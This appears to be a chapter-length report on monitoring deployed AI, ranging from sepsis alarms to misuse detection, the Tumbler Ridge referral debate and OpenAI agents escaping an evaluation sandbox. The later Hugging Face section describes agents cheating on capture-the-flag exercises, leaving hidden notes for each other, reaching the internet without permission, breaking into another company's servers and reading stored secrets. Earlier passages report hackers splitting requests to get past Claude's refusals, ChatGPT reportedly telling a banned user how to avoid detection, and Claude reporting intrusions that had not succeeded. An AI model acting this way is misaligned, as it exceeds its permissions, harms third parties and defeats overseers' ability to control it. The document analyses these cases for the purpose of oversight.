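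For some diseases, the outcome takes months or years to appear. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests watching an earlier outcome as a warning sign. Staff monitoring a model that predicts survival at 30 days, for example, could check its predictions against survival at five days.

As with ChatGPT's ratings, averages are not enough, so the programme should report results by age, sex, ethnicity and type of ward. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no large differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated with different rates of sepsis. However, results for small groups are uncertain. Michigan had only 32 Asian patients with sepsis in the four months of the study. If the model found 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 43% to 77%, and the hospital would need to collect data for longer to tell a good result from a poor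 one.

Staff then look for drift, a change over time in the patients, the data or the model's accuracy. Van Calster and colleagues, in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), list ageing populations, new treatments and new ways of recording data as causes. A hospital can plot the number of alerts and the model's accuracy each month and investigate when a figure leaves its normal range. Some figures will leave that range by chance. If staff run 20 separate checks a quarter, each with a 5% false alarm rate, they should expect about one false warning. Dolin, Li and colleagues, in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), therefore want monitoring methods with guaranteed limits on false alarms and missed changes.

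It is best to decide in advance what will trigger action, because a bad number is easy to explain away once seen. *SMART* (2026), a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, gives an example in which staff review the model quarterly and must revalidate it if its AUC falls below 0.72 or the prevalence of the condition shifts by more than 10%. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (2026) recommends monthly reviews for routine monitoring, with minimum sample sizes so that a few unusual patients don't trigger a response.

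Someone must then have the authority to act. If the model still ranks patients well but produces too many alerts, the hospital can raise the threshold and accept that it will find fewer cases. If accuracy has fallen, the hospital can retrain the model on recent patients. It should withdraw the model if neither works, or if staff have stopped responding to the alerts. Withdrawal is also risky if staff have come to depend on the alarm. The four health systems could not test both versions silently side by side because they already relied on the alerts for patient care.

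### How treatment distorts the results

A sepsis alarm can seem less accurate than it is when it helps staff prevent sepsis. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without an alarm. The model flags 300 patients, including 60 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 60%. Staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent sepsis in 30 of them. The records now contain 70 cases, of which the model flagged 30. Its sensitivity seems to have fallen to 43%, and the share of flagged patients with sepsis has fallen from 20% to 10%, although the model predicts as well as before. If treatment had prevented all 60 cases, measured sensitivity would be zero.

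In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect with a published hospital model. They added treatments for patients the model had flagged and removed some of the bad outcomes. The measured AUC dropped as treatment became more frequent and effective, even though the model had not changed. A hospital that interpreted the drop as a decline in the model might abandon an alarm that was saving lives.

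The hospital could withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy among them, but this may put those patients at risk. It could watch death rates instead, but these also change with the seasons and with other treatments. Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that estimates how many cases the alarm prevented:

sensitivity = 1 − (cases without an alert) / (recorded cases + prevented cases).

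In the example, this is 1 − 40/(70 + 30), or 60%, which is the true figure. The 30 prevented cases are hard to count because the hospital has to estimate how well the treatment works and how much more often staff gave it after the alarm arrived. The estimate will be wrong if doctors tend to treat sicker patients and the records don't fully show who was sicker. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it would need to be adapted for a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

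Treatment can distort the results in the other direction too. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient who would not otherwise have received them. Those orders meet half of the four health systems' definition of sepsis, so the alert can help make its own prediction come true. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, but they find some reassurance in recorded sepsis rates, which stayed close to historical levels after the switch. This is only partly reassuring, because the two distortions could have cancelled out and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version.

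A model can score well after release even as its use harms patients. If doctors give less treatment to patients whom a model expects to die, more of those patients may die, and the model will look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) therefore warns against judging a model in use by its AUC alone. The hospital also needs to know what staff did after each alert and whether patient outcomes improved.

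### Recalls and missing plans

Few AI medical devices have been recalled. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found recalls for 43 of the 903 devices (4.8%) that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised. Half of those recalls came within about 1.2 years of authorisation. Only 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical performance study. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also found few formal withdrawals, and found that missing information on clinical studies was one of the strongest predictors of a recall. This association doesn't show that a study would have prevented any particular recall.

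The low recall rate is only mildly reassuring, because a company can't recall a device for a fault that nobody has noticed. A gradual loss of accuracy is especially easy to overlook. Only 9% of registered AI health tools had a surveillance plan, and having a plan doesn't guarantee that anyone carries it out. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance, quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, says manufacturers should have a plan to monitor performance after release.

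### Monitoring general-purpose AI

Chatbots and agents are harder to monitor than a sepsis alarm, which has one purpose and a fairly clear outcome. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops with more than 250 participants in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers on the subject. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), divides monitoring into six categories. The hospital examples below illustrate them.

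| Category | What it checks | Example for a sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Sensitivity has fallen since last year |
| Operational | Whether the service runs reliably | Scores arrive an hour late |
| Human factors | How people and the system affect each other | Nurses dismiss alerts without reading them |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | An intruder alters the patient data |
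| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and policies | The hospital skips a required review |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people and society | Hospitals across a region overuse antibiotics |

The participants often didn't know what to measure. Many uses of a chatbot have no later diagnosis to show whether an answer was right. Staff can ask users, but one participant said that pop-up surveys mostly attract unhappy users. Human factors, which include OpenAI's trouble with flattery, came up more often in the workshops than in the literature. Rao and colleagues take this as a possible sign that human factors have been neglected.

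The company that makes a model, the one that runs it and the one that builds a product on it may also each hold only part of the record. More detailed logs make faults easier to find but expose more about users. Monitoring agents on long tasks is expensive, and customers may not want to pay for it. Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, may have no central organisation able to monitor their use. Rao and colleagues report these problems without testing any solutions, and leave open who should monitor, how often and who must fix any faults found.

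Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, think governments should link the scattered records of which industries use which models, how people use the resulting products, and what incidents and effects follow. If complaints about biased hiring rose in several companies at once, for example, data on use might show that they all screen applicants with the same model, which none of the companies could discover from its own records. Governments could begin with voluntary requests and public reports, then make some reporting compulsory, as EU law already does for certain systems.

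The most serious objection is privacy, because people put personal and medical details into chatbots. Stein and colleagues suggest using anonymous data and logs that users agree to share, but people may behave differently or refuse to take part if they know others may read their conversations. Monitoring also needs funding. Industry-funded monitoring can be poor, while independent researchers need money and access. Companies worry that figures on use would help competitors, and details of misuse could help attackers. Requiring a company to report how much misuse it detects also gives it a reason to look less hard.

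Some of the privacy problem may be avoidable. The four health systems in the sepsis study each analysed their own patient records and shared only the results. AI companies could report to a government in the same way. But the health systems had first agreed on what counted as sepsis, and AI companies and regulators have not agreed on what counts as an AI incident.

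## Watching users for misuse: an espionage campaign and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Companies that provide chatbots monitor the people who use them, because someone can misuse a model that did well in every test. Anthropic caught a group of hackers this way in September 2025. In June 2025, OpenAI closed the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian teenager who was describing gun violence to ChatGPT, but decided not to tell the police. In February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

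### How a provider monitors its users

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT for misuse. Software first screens what users write, upload and do. It uses classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories, such as threatening and harmless), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known files.

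Trained employees then read the flagged material, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They need this context because people also write about violence in novels, history essays and arguments about the news, and because a message that looks harmless alone may belong to a worrying pattern across several conversations. A reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules or pass the case on for closer review. If the breach justifies a ban, OpenAI closes all the user's accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

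Staff investigate a small number of cases in depth, assessing the danger against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". If a user shows signs of self-harm, the company instead offers sources of help, under the policy described in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*.

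A company needs stronger evidence for actions that are harder to reverse. It can reasonably close an account on evidence too weak to justify calling the police, because an appeal can reverse a mistaken ban but can't undo a mistaken police visit.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that a provider has 10 million accounts and that 100 of them belong to people who really intend violence. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100. It also has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which means that it wrongly flags one harmless account in every thousand. There are 9,999,900 harmless accounts, so it flags about 10,000 of those. The share of flags that are right is

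90 / (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%.

The detector wrongly flags only a small share of accounts, but just one account in 100,000 is a real threat, so false alarms outnumber real threats by more than 100 to one. At MetroHealth, where nearly 2% of patient encounters involved sepsis, a much less accurate alarm was right about one in five of the patients it flagged.

Human reviewers improve these odds. Suppose they recognise 80% of the real threats among the flagged accounts and mistake only 1% of the harmless ones for threats.

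| Stage | Real threats | Harmless accounts | Share that are real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept after human review | 72 | About 100 | 42% |

Even after careful review, more than half of the remaining people are harmless, and the company has missed 28 of the 100 threats. If each review takes ten minutes, checking all the flags takes almost 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one employee. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and a single pass over that many accounts would produce about 800,000 false alarms at the same error rate.

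Engineers can make the detector more sensitive, but it will then flag more harmless people. If a new setting caught 95 threats instead of 90 but raised the false-positive rate to 0.3%, the provider would flag 20,000 more harmless people. All of these rates are invented, but any detector of very rare events has the same problem unless its false-positive rate is close to the base rate.

Some misuse is easier to recognise. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, the company sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. Software can check uploaded images against a list of known illegal ones, but there is no similar list for what people write before a shooting.

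### The espionage campaign that Anthropic called GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers who were using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations' computers. It labelled the group GTG-1002 and judged that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

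The hackers got past Claude's training by pretending to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms. They also gave Claude tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, so a reviewer who read one request at a time could have approved them all. The volume and persistence of the activity were harder to disguise. At the attack's peak, Claude handled thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second, and Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Monitoring after release can catch misuse that trained refusals let through, although every layer has flaws. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of layering defence in depth.

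Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It closed accounts as it found them, which limited the damage but may also have warned the hackers. It notified authorities and industry partners, and told affected organisations "as appropriate", which leaves unclear how many of the 30 targets it warned. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on earlier detection. The public learned of the campaign on 13 November, about two months after Anthropic detected it. The company does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it went undetected.

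Anthropic did not publish enough evidence for outside researchers to check its account. It named no victims and released no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the hackers used, which other organisations could have searched for in their own records. It did not explain why it attributed the group to the Chinese state. It estimated that Claude had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but did not say how it calculated the percentage.

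Some of this silence can be justified. Victims often want privacy, and details of how a company caught one group can help others avoid detection. Anthropic may also have given the indicators to authorities privately. But it could probably have outlined its reasons for blaming China without harming anyone.

The central claim is still fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent a story in which its own product helped spies break into government agencies. The more impressive details deserve more caution, because a formidable attack also advertises Claude. Anthropic ended its account by arguing that defenders need Claude because attackers can use it so effectively. Claude's own records are also unreliable. During the campaign it sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so investigators could not treat each reported success as a real intrusion.

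Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it was finding more and more malicious users who appeared to combine several companies' models. One operation, probably of Russian origin, had returned after a ban and was using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. If a group divides its work this way, each provider may see only the harmless-looking part, so providers need to share warnings. Anthropic has continued to publish cases, and a catalogue entry for its September 2026 report lists dozens of numbered groups.

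### What OpenAI knew before the shooting

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people. She then killed five pupils and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. Ten days later, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI confirmed that it had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June.

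O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. An automated system flagged the shooter's account, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account in June 2025 but made no referral. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* gives the threshold for a referral at the time as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, which the RCMP confirmed in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*.

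Accounts of the discussion inside the company are less certain because they come from the Journal's unnamed sources. Castanet, relaying the Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. According to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, some employees took her writing as a sign of potential real-world violence and wanted to alert the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it.

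The threshold required a danger to be imminent as well as credible. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which sounds stricter than a test of risk, since a person can be dangerous before making a plan. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right in June that nothing was imminent. If so, the fault would lie in the rule rather than in how staff applied it. The employees who wanted to call the police seem to have been asking whether she was dangerous at all.

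The same disagreement had arisen over other users. Mint describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 where staff from several departments discussed about ten cases to settle the criteria for referrals. OpenAI was then making roughly 15 to 30 referrals a year. Its investigators wanted many more, while its lawyers argued for more privacy. The company had reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting, but not a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. As far as employees knew in May 2026, the Texas teenager had not committed any violence.

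The Texas case matters for judging the decision about Van Rootselaar because OpenAI's reviewers had to choose a rule for all the users who looked similar, most of whom would probably never hurt anyone. Critics who look only at the user who went on to kill will find any failure to report indefensible. But a rule that left the Texan unreported is also hard to defend, even though nothing is known to have happened, because his map and photographs went well beyond fantasy.

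Van Rootselaar returned to ChatGPT after the ban using a second account. OpenAI already had a system to detect banned users who returned, but the company discovered this account only after police had released her name. It then gave that account to the police as well.

### The changes OpenAI made

According to O'Leary, OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria "several months" before her letter of 26 February. A user no longer had to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack for staff to judge that there might be an imminent risk. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June under the new criteria. The formal threshold still requires an imminent and credible risk, so the main change is how much evidence staff need to meet it.

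If O'Leary's dates are right, OpenAI probably adopted the looser criteria before the shooting. It could then have reviewed the accounts it had banned under the old rule, starting with those its staff had disagreed about. O'Leary does not mention any such review.

OpenAI also promised Canada a direct point of contact for the police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of its automated detectors' settings. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town. Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting* quotes him as saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

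The clearest sign of a change in practice is OpenAI's claim to have made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, compared with the earlier 15 to 30. OpenAI gave no breakdown by country or outcome. The two figures may not count quite the same things, but a difference in definitions is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

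OpenAI has also added responses less drastic than calling the police. Since July it has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their child's account for breaking its rules on violence. In October it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation automatically when a user seemed fixated on violence, and that OpenAI might suspend the account if this kept happening. These measures do less harm than a police report when OpenAI misjudges a user, but they may also be less effective when the threat is real, since a user can move to another account or another chatbot, as Van Rootselaar did after a full ban.

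### Claims that remain unproven

In September 2026 the magazine Mother Jones published the first public description of what the two accounts contained. Its reporter, Mark Follman, told CTV News that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) relays his main findings. Van Rootselaar reportedly used her second account to tell ChatGPT about the ban, and ChatGPT explained how to avoid being flagged again. It sometimes refused her violent requests, but she could often get an answer by rewording them.

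If this is accurate, the second account was a worse failure than the decision in June, because OpenAI had already identified this user as dangerous enough to ban, and she then had months of further conversations. Follman asked whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account and got no answer, so outsiders don't know whether the detector missed her or raised an alarm that nobody acted on. A miss would call for a better detector, while an alarm without a response would call for more reviewers or different priorities.

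The evidence for the account is incomplete. Narcity's *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* notes that the magazine did not describe its sources, and OpenAI has not released the chats. On 24 November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described another media report alleging that ChatGPT advised the shooter on accessories for 3D-printed weapons.

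By May, families of the victims had filed seven lawsuits accusing OpenAI of wrongful death, negligence and aiding and abetting the shooting. Their lawyers allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", and that it tells banned users how to resume using the service. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson, suggests that OpenAI "potentially knew about the shooting before it happened". The confirmed facts support the weaker claim that OpenAI knew a user had written about gun violence and that it had considered whether she was a threat.

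British Columbia sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 21 September, alleging negligence and a defective product. It wants the company to pay for a new school, among other costs. In its complaint, quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, the province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the families' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where any damages would probably be much smaller.

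A call to police might have prevented the attack, but nobody can be sure. Police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. A report in June could have prompted another visit or a closer look at her access to guns. Police could also have added it to their records without acting on it, since those records had not led anyone to foresee a shooting.

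### When to call the police

The main argument for a lower threshold is that missing an attack is much worse than sending police to someone harmless. Suppose it is 1,000 times as bad, and that police would prevent half of the attacks reported to them. Reporting someone then does more good than harm if the chance that they are a real threat is above about 0.2%. In the earlier example, a flagged person has a 0.9% chance of being a real threat even before anyone reviews the flag, so by this calculation all 10,000 flagged people should be reported to the police without any review.

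The recommendation is absurd because the police could not investigate 10,000 people properly. If so many reports cut the share of attacks they stop from one in two to one in a hundred, the break-even chance would rise to about 9%. Flags that no one had reviewed would fall far below that, but cases that survived human review, with a 42% chance of being real, would be well above it. This is a reasonable argument for careful review followed by a threshold well below "more likely than not". The result depends on the invented ratio of 1,000 to one, and someone who thinks police visits do more harm will want a higher threshold.

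Police can also know things that a chatbot company cannot. If OpenAI's reviewers give a user a 5% chance of being a real threat, and officers then find that police once removed guns from the user's home, the chance rises to about 34%, assuming such a record is ten times as common among real threats as among harmless people. Neither the company nor the police would reach that figure alone. In Van Rootselaar's case, OpenAI had the violent writing and the police had the record of firearms, but nobody combined the two before February. This is the strongest reason to think a referral might have helped.

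OpenAI's objection concerns the people affected by false alarms. In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company says police arriving unannounced at a user's home can be distressing. Mint reports that OpenAI is particularly concerned about young people and their families. A novelist or an angry teenager may have only written something ugly in what felt like private. The visit could also leave a police record that affects how officers treat the person next time.

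Monitoring intrudes on users' privacy well before any referral. In the example, employees read the conversations of 10,000 harmless people, some of whom will have discussed their health or their marriage. OpenAI reduces the intrusion by limiting which staff can see this material and requiring them to keep it confidential, but it cannot remove it. A developer that monitors its own agents does not have this problem. Privacy can also protect the company. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI refused to show provincial officials the shooter's conversations, although the RCMP says every company has complied with the police force's requests. Investigators can therefore examine what OpenAI missed, but the public has to rely on a magazine's reporting.

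Users who fear the police may stop asking for help. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) gives OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people a week, show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. OpenAI's threshold covers harm to others, so most of these people would not be referred to the police, but a desperate person is unlikely to have read the policy. Someone who wants to resist violent thoughts has even more reason to keep quiet, and ChatGPT could not then direct them to a doctor or a friend. Nobody knows how many people would react this way, so it is hard to weigh this objection against the risk of a shooting.

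Part of the answer may be to alert someone other than the police. OpenAI can notify the parents of a teenager with a linked account, and in April it announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for times when they need support. A parent is less frightening than a police officer and may know whether there is a gun in the house. But the parent may also be the problem, and an adult who is planning an attack is unlikely to name a contact. These options suit cases where reviewers are worried but not convinced that there is a threat.

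For now, the company largely decides for itself whether to report a user to the authorities. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI suspended the accounts of people who had asked how to make poisons and biological weapons but reported none of them to the authorities, and that no law required it to. The incident reports that some US states now require from developers are a separate duty. Sharma wants mandatory rules for AI companies. A legal threshold for reporting would stop providers from setting their own according to cost or reputation. But it could also encourage them to report every doubtful case to avoid blame, which would send the police so many false alarms that referrals become useless.

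Whoever sets the threshold will need to know how well it works. OpenAI plans to publish its first report on community safety in early 2027, with anonymised examples and data for the second half of 2026. A count of referrals would not be enough to judge the threshold. The police would also need to tell OpenAI how many referrals involved a real danger, and OpenAI would need to find out how many of the users it banned but did not report went on to commit violence. Even then, the figures would have the same flaw as the sepsis alarm's, because when officers visit someone who then does nothing, the figures would not show whether the referral was a mistake or prevented an attack.

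## The Hugging Face intrusion: warnings missed during an evaluation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI staff had noticed warning signs in May, June and early July, but the company did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

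OpenAI published its fullest account in a technical report on 26 August, with a summary called *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An outside investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers what the agents did but not how OpenAI responded to the warnings.

### A hacking test with the safeguards off

The agents were working on capture-the-flag exercises from ExploitGym, and the rules allowed them to reach each hidden text only through one particular flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some of those were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and 93% of the exercises they later discussed with each other were among the 198.

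OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a shared service inside OpenAI's network, and they found ways to misuse it. Because this was a capability test, OpenAI had also turned off protections that are present in the versions of its models that customers use. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

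| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff knew | Who could stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | During training, agents that were supposed to work alone left each other notes in Artifactory and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed both around 26 May | Whoever ran the training; OpenAI has not said whether the team told them |
| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious scanning of the network | On-call responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop; OpenAI has not said who had the final say |
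| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the agents' heavy activity made Artifactory crash | Responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of the service | Responders, who took Artifactory offline |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resumed | Response leaders did not grasp that agents had been coordinating | Whoever approved the restart; OpenAI has not named them |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nothing | OpenAI could have ended the runs; Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems, and did |
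| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Staff learned of the attack but did not know who was behind it | OpenAI, if it had known |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym | Responders, who began stopping the runs that day |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible | OpenAI, which blocked ExploitGym completely |
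| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack | | |

### The decision to let the run continue

By the end of their investigation on 27 June, the responders had found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The break-in at Hugging Face happened two weeks later.

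OpenAI has not explained the responders' reasoning. One plausible explanation is that a hacking alarm is hard to interpret during a hacking test, because staff who see agents scanning a network may conclude that the test is working. But each exercise gave the agent a program to attack, and Artifactory was not that program, so the responders had evidence that the agents were going beyond their task. A mistaken stop would also have done little harm, since OpenAI could have rerun the exercises. By contrast, when OpenAI's reviewers considered reporting a ChatGPT user, they had to weigh the chance of sending police to a harmless person's home.

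The staff may also have been under pressure to finish. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of a New York Times article based partly on internal emails. According to the article, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. This suggests that the executives knew about the gap in monitoring, but it doesn't show what the on-call staff were thinking on 27 June.

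Workload is another possibility. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters report in which people familiar with OpenAI's training say that many evaluations run at once and that there is more data than employees can easily follow. A responder who knew about both the May observations and the June alert would have had reason to suspect a lasting problem rather than one odd run. OpenAI has not said whether anyone on call that day knew about the May observations.

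In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's report does not describe its employees' reasoning. The complaint is fair, because a tired responder, an unclear rule and a manager worried about a deadline would each need a different remedy. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" prompted an earlier response, but wrote "should have" in its summary, published the same day.

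### The partial repair in July

The alert on 5 July led to much firmer action. Responders took Artifactory offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used to gain administrator control. OpenAI reported the underlying flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, and began using a rebuilt version on 6 July. The rebuild also wiped the message board.

This was a competent response to a software flaw, but closing one route did not change the agents' learned habit of looking for another. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the message board and the forbidden internet access were available. In some training tasks, the model had also earned rewards for getting round a broken or missing tool in ways OpenAI had not intended. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart. Later that day they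 set up a new message board.

According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not know on 5 July that the message board existed or how significant the agents' communication was. Responders had already identified the board on 27 June, so the finding had either not reached those leaders or had reached them without a clear explanation. OpenAI had kept the old service's storage, which presumably included the agents' messages. Someone could have read a sample before restarting the evaluations and asked why agents that were meant to be isolated were sharing passwords.

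### The break-in and its discovery

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet and posted them to the message board. The break-in began early the next morning. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. OpenAI mentions no alert of its own during these three days.

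Hugging Face's security staff detected the attack and stopped it. They attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system, but did not know whose it was, and called in the FBI. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, agents began targeting OpenAI's internal network. An alert about this activity, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, led OpenAI to its own agents. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords and other secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool.

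The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's server address in its own investigation. OpenAI's first public statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had detected the attack on its own systems, stopped it and told the public.

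Stopping the models completely took longer than stopping the test. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still in use and shut it down too. Lu (2026) warns in *Safe AI Evaluation* that stopping an agent may leave programs or delegated tasks running, and recommends that someone who did not order the shutdown check what is still active and what access remains.

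### Chain-of-thought monitoring

In chain-of-thought monitoring, another AI model reads an agent's written reasoning and actions and looks for signs of misconduct, such as cheating, deception or attempts to get past security. If it finds any, it alerts staff, who can read the passage and decide what to do.

This would have been useful on 27 June. A network alarm can show that an agent scanned a network, but the agent's reasoning may show whether it thought the scan was part of its task. The agents in this incident were often very explicit. One described using a leaked credential against Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against its goal of finding a solution. Another called the attack unethical and declined to join.

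OpenAI already used this kind of monitoring on many training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It had a reason to turn off refusals and safety classifiers, which would have lowered the agents' scores. But monitoring that reports only to staff, which Lu calls silent monitoring, does not affect the scores, so the need for a realistic test does not explain the omission. Lu recommends that testers relax only the safeguards inside the test and keep the outer barriers in force.

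OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. Nobody outside the company has checked this retrospective estimate. When OpenAI reviewed the incident, it adjusted its monitors to catch more of this behaviour. It has not said whether the monitors behind the estimate include those adjustments, or how many false alarms they would have raised in the same runs. A capable agent may also change its behaviour to evade monitoring.

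Even if the estimate of "more than a day" is right, the page could have come as late as the early hours of 10 July, when the agents had already been back online for two days. A page also helps only if staff act on it, and OpenAI had let the run continue after receiving an alert two weeks before the break-in.

### The 30-minute rule and the new response plan

OpenAI's monitoring system is now meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff at any hour. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false alarm.

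The second limit requires staff to show that nothing is wrong before they continue. On 27 June they continued because they saw no need to stop. If the new rule had applied, they could not have met it, because their own investigation had found a problem.

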